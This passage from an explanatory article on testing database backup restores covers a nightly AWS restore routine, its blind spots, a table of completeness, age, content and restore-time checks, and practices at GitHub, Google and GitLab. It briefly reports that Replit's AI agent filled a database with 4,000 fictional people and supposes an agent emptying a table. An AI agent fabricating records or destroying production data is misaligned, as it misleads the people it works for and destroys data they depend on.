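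GitLab.com was back sooner than Gmail, even though Google is a far larger company with more staff, so rehearsal doesn't guarantee a fast restore. But Google knew that its last copy existed and could be loaded, while GitLab depended on a snapshot somebody had happened to take. Email sent to the affected Gmail users during a 20-hour period probably never reached their mailboxes, so even a complete restore couldn't recover it.

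### A nightly restore test

Restore tests don't require Google's resources. Grigorev built one for DataTalks.Club that runs every night without him:

1. At 02:00, AWS makes its usual automated backup.
2. At about 03:00, a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. Another program runs a simple query on the new database, such as counting the rows in the table of emails.
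4. If the query works, the program stops the new database, so that he pays for its storage but not for running it.
5. The routine deletes the copy from the night before.

This proves that AWS can turn the backup into a working database. It also leaves a recent copy that he can start quickly if production fails.

Counting only the emails can still miss a serious loss. If an agent empties the table of homework answers at 22:00, the 02:00 backup contains the empty table. The emails are intact, so the query that counts them succeeds, and the routine deletes yesterday's copy, which still had the answers. Counting the answers would catch the loss only if the test compared the result with an expected number, because counting an empty table returns zero, not an error. A count also can't show whether the records are real. Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had also filled a database with 4,000 records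 of fictional people.

A few more checks close most of these gaps:

| Check | What to do | Problem it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Count the rows in every important table and compare them with yesterday's | An emptied or missing table |
| Age | Find the newest record and check that it dates from shortly before the backup | A job that keeps copying old data |
| Content | Compare some old records that should never change with saved values | Overwritten or invented data |
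| Restore time | Measure the time until the application works, and compare it with the target | A database that has outgrown the plan |

A test that tolerated a 1% fall in the number of rows would miss the loss of about 19,000 of DataTalks.Club's 1.9 million answers in one night. In a table where rows should never disappear, any fall should trigger an alarm. If a check fails, the routine should keep yesterday's copy until somebody has looked at both that copy and the new one.

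Restore time can grow without anyone noticing. GitHub's *Today's Outage* describes an automated test that mistakenly ran against the production database and destroyed it. Most tables were small, but one large table of events slowed the restore so much that staff decided to skip that table. A company that times each table during restore tests can decide in advance which ones to load first.

Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends testing the whole application with the restored data, outside production. Opening one customer's order in the restored application would reveal a missing encryption key or lost permissions, which a database query might not. Google's own checklist includes whether there are enough machines for the restore and whether the restore depends on anything outside the company's control, such as a tape store that closes at night.

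According to its handbook, GitLab now makes a full database backup every hour, and an alarm goes off if one is missing. Every day it restores its databases to a new system and runs queries on them, and every hour it restores a randomly chosen disk that stores code and looks for recent changes. It doesn't run these tests on files in object storage because versioning and soft deletion protect them. That is a weak reason, since someone with the right permission can turn both off.

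Automated tests check the software but not whether staff can carry out a recovery, so GitLab also holds recovery drills every quarter and records the recovery time and recovery point for each procedure. A useful drill starts with the alarm rather than the restore. The person who normally manages the backups should only watch, so that the drill tests whether anyone else can find the recovery login and pause a purge.
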